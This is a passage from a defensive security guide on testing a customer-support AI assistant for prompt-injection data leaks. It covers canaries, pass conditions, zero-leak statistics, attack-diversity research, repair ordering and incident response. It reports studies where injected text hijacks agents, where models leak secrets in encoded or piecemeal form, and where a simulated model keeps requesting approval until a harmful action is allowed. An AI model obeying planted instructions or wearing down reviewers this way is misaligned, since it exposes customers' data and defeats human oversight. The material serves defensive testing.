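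A tenant's canary should sit in a passage about an ordinary subject, such as a duplicate invoice, because a search would almost never return a passage containing only a random string, and the test would pass without testing anything. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses a similar idea as a defence, adding random tokens to retrieved text because a normal answer is unlikely to repeat them.

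The team then searches every outbound channel and every log, including replies, ticket notes, the proxy's records, server-name lookups and error messages. It also sets up a test server to stand in for the attacker's. Any request to this server counts as a failure, whatever it contains, because the model may have encoded the canary. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, found that searching output for an exact match scored only 0.73 at detecting credential theft, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also warn that a model can leak a secret one character at a time over many turns. A search that finds no canary therefore doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

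Canary keys are useful in the live system too. Chauhan and Revankar calculate that if a thief picks one key at random from *m* real keys and *k* fakes, the chance of picking a fake is *k* / (*m* + *k*). With five of each, that is 50%. The thief is more likely to avoid the fakes if something in the context shows which keys work. The helpdesk's models can't read any real keys, so *m* is zero and any key a thief gets from them is fake. An attempt to use one should set off an alarm. Canary documents belong in a few made-up tenants in the live system, because a false invoice in a real customer's account could end up in a genuine reply.

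Each test must also be able to fail, so before trusting a pass, the team switches off the control in the test copy and confirms that the canary leaks.

### One test for each design error

| Design error | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Key within the model's reach | Replace each key with a canary, then run tickets that use every tool and cause every kind of error | No canary key appears in a model's input, a tool result or a trace, and every service refuses the old keys |
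| Ticket and records in one context | Put different canaries in a ticket and in the sender's account, and save the full input of every model call | No call contains both, and only permitted values pass from the reader to the planner |
| Tenant filter applied after the search | Search as one tenant for the exact wording of another's canary passage, then search without naming a tenant | The first search returns none of the other tenant's text, the second returns an error, and the smallest tenants still get their own best passages |
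| General tool | Call each handler with other tenants' record numbers, outside addresses and disguised values | Every handler refuses, and the live tool list matches the reviewed one |
| Open destination | Try to reach the test server from every program that runs tools or displays answers, including through redirects and images | The test server receives nothing, not even a server-name lookup |
| Raw logs | Put a canary in every field of a ticket and an account, then cause an error | The vendor's store contains none of them, and opening the flagged run loads nothing from outside |

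The check on small tenants is there because a late filter can pass a leak test and still lose their answers.

In tests for mixed contexts, the saved inputs matter more than the model's behaviour. *AgentSecBench* (2026) records whether a protected value is still visible to the model after a defence is applied, which distinguishes defences that close the channel from those that only make the model less likely to obey attackers. If a canary from the account is in the same input as the ticket, the design fails even if the model never repeats the canary.

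A design must meet all six conditions to pass. A good score in tests with the model running doesn't make up for failing one.

### What zero leaks can show

Once the code tests pass, the team adds the model and sends it hostile tickets. This measures how often an attack gets started, and it can uncover harm that the rules permit, such as a reply that gives a customer false instructions. The team should judge an attack's success by its effect, such as a canary reaching a channel. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two automated graders scored the same 14,560 runs and found similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%. But one found partial successes in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

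Suppose 300 hostile tickets produce no leaks. If each ticket independently has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that don't appear in a trial. Their shortcut, the "rule of three", is that if none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

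At a rate of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Trials with no leaks | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Even these limits hold only if the test attacks resemble the ones that real attackers will use. Rahman and Kim ran 200 trials of overt attacks on GPT-4o without a leak, which implies a limit of about 1.5%, but that limit did not apply to their reworded pages. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied. For the helpdesk, that means asking whether the team watched every channel and how much the 300 tickets differed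 from one another.

Test results for a model also go out of date. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a more capable automated attacker could reliably get models to follow instructions in tool results, including models that people had considered robust on Gray Swan's public benchmark. The instructions called for harmless, random actions, so the test measured whether a model obeys text it shouldn't, separately from whether it recognises danger.

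Repeated attempts did not raise the estimated attack success rate against a fixed rule when Aljumaily and colleagues ran 13 tasks with Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated that, with only a warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded 77% of the time on the first attempt and 85% of the time within ten. With the task-bound monitor, the figure was 8% for both one attempt and ten. The model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of all runs, but with the monitor, attacks succeeded in only one task, where the attacker falsified a report that the agent had permission to write.

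A reviewer learns little about a fixed rule from more trials. They need to know whether the tests covered every kind of call and ran on the configuration that is now live. For a model, the reviewer needs to know the number and variety of attacks and the date of the test.

### Counting paths instead of successful attacks

Vendors like to report how many attacks they tested against, but a large collection may contain mostly versions of the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) studied this in November 2026 using PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published programs that learn to write prompt injections. Both attacked the same small models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, producing 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%, producing 4,282.

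He and colleagues then trained copies of each model to resist one collection or the other. They tested the copies with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks from a different benchmark and recorded the result for whichever kind worked best.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Hijacked after training on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
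| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised (copying good examples) | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is wide, and the Llama collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The results therefore show how the models perform on known weak spots, not how often attacks succeed in general.

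He and colleagues attribute this to the programs reusing a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this explanation, they sorted the attacks by technique and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early.

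They also built a program that earns an extra reward for using a new technique. It collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the lowest hijack rates in all four settings, so a large number of attacks was not itself the problem. The researchers caution that they haven't checked the language model's ratings against human ones, and that a lack of variety may not be the only cause.

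Human testers repeat themselves too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that Gray Swan ran. Its count of successful attacks excludes identical copies but includes near-copies. In the sample analysed, one person used a single template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Successes also grew roughly in line with attempts, so a team that tries twice as often can expect about twice as many "findings" even if it discovers no new weakness.

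The helpdesk team should therefore group its results by path (the source, store and channel on its map) and by the missing control that left the path open. If 300 hostile tickets all send data out through the web-request tool, they count as one finding, and removing the tool fixes it. A single ticket that leaks a canary through a server-name lookup is also one finding and deserves as much attention. For each path, the report should list the techniques tried. *AutoPI* (2026), another automated attack program, reports the diversity of its techniques separately from its success rate.

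### What to fix first

Tests of an existing application usually find more faults than a team can fix in a week. A simple rule is to rank each error by how many customers' data one successful attack could reach without a second fault. If two errors expose the same customers, the team first fixes the one that takes less work. The table applies this rule to the helpdesk's first design, with rough guesses of the work each fix would take.

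| Order | Error | What one success can reach | Work to close the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General web-request tool | Everything in the context, including the key to all 1,000 accounts | An hour to switch it off |
| 2 | Full traces sent to the vendor | The same key and every customer's tickets, for anyone who gets into the vendor's store | An hour to stop sending text, and a request to delete old traces |
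| 3 | Database key in the system prompt | All 1,000 accounts, until somebody revokes the key | A day to move the key into code and revoke the old one |
| 4 | Lookups that accept any account | All 1,000 accounts, through the reply email | Four days |
| 5 | Live links and images in replies | One customer's records | A day |
| 6 | Ticket and records in one context | One customer's records | Four weeks |
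| 7 | Tenant filter applied after the search | Nothing, unless the filter also has a bug | Three weeks |

Closing a path protects data only if the data has no other way out. Data can still leave through the reply email until the fourth repair is finished, so staff should send replies by hand until then.

Splitting the reader from the planner takes the most work of any repair in the table. It can come last because, after the first four repairs, a hostile ticket can mostly reach only the data of the customer who sent it. That placement is debatable, and a team whose tenant filter has failed before could reasonably move the split up to fifth.

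### When to review again

An approval applies to the version that the team tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording exact versions of the model, the prompts and the tool definitions, and requiring fresh approval when tool definitions change. These changes should trigger a new review:

- **A new model version, or an edit to a prompt or tool description.** The team repeats the tests with the model running. Results for fixed rules still stand.
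- **A new tool or connector, or wider rights for an existing key.** The team repeats the direct calls and updates the map.
- **A new source of text, or new people who can write to an old one.** Opening the support form to people without accounts would count.
- **A new place that receives or displays answers**, such as a Slack channel or a mobile app.
- **New stored data**, including a cache, an index, a memory or a summary.
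- **A new logging vendor, tracing library or logging setting.**

The direct calls take little effort to repeat, so they can run automatically before every release. Tests of the model should also run on a schedule, perhaps every three months, because attackers' methods improve even when the application stays the same.

### Signs of an open path in live use

Some events prove that a path is open, such as a canary appearing outside its own tenant, an attempt to use a fake key, or a customer's report of seeing someone else's document. The company should treat each of them as a leak.

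Other events show only that something may have steered the model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* found that in 21.6% of runs, planted text reached the model without completing even part of the attack, and calls these runs useful candidates for review. At the helpdesk, staff should look at:

- **Refused calls.** The planner chooses from fixed lists, so refusals should be rare. If two a day is normal, 40 in one morning needs an explanation.
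- **Web addresses that code removed from replies**, particularly addresses on a domain that staff don't recognise.
- **Identical ticket text from several tenants**, which the keyed digests in the routine record reveal.
- **Repeated approval requests from one ticket.** Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully controlled model with a human reviewer and no monitor. When the model could ask as often as it liked, it eventually got a seriously harmful action approved in every run. A limit of one request per run cut this to 17%. The reviewer's error rate in the simulation was an assumption, so the exact figures matter less than the value of a limit.

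Alarms also break without anyone noticing, so once a month the team can send a canary from a made-up tenant through each channel and check that the alarm goes off.

### The first hours after a leak

An automated attacker can copy a lot of data in a few minutes, so staff need the authority to shut off the assistant's outbound channels even if they don't yet understand what happened.

1. **Stop sending and keep the evidence.** Staff switch replies to drafts and block all outside traffic at the proxy. They leave the hostile ticket and any sandbox as they are, and place a hold on the raw text so that the 30-day limit doesn't delete it.
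2. **Revoke keys.** Staff rotate every key within the affected program's reach, as after any exposure.
3. **Find every copy of the planted text.** It may also be in other tickets, the search index, saved answers or customer histories. Staff remove those copies from anything a model reads, or the attack could start again when replies resume.
4. **Work out what left.** The routine records list the lookups and passages in each affected run. Unless the proxy's records prove otherwise, the company should assume that everything in those contexts got out, because encoded data may look like nonsense.
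5. **Tell the affected customers.** Breach-notification laws may allow only a few days, and the helpdesk's tenants may have to notify their own customers and regulators in turn.

Blocking the attacker's server is a useful first step, but the attacker can easily switch to a new address. Before turning automatic replies back on, the team reproduces the leak in the test copy with a canary, closes the path and shows that the same test now passes. If the team can't reproduce the leak, it doesn't know which path the attacker used, and staff keep checking every draft by hand.
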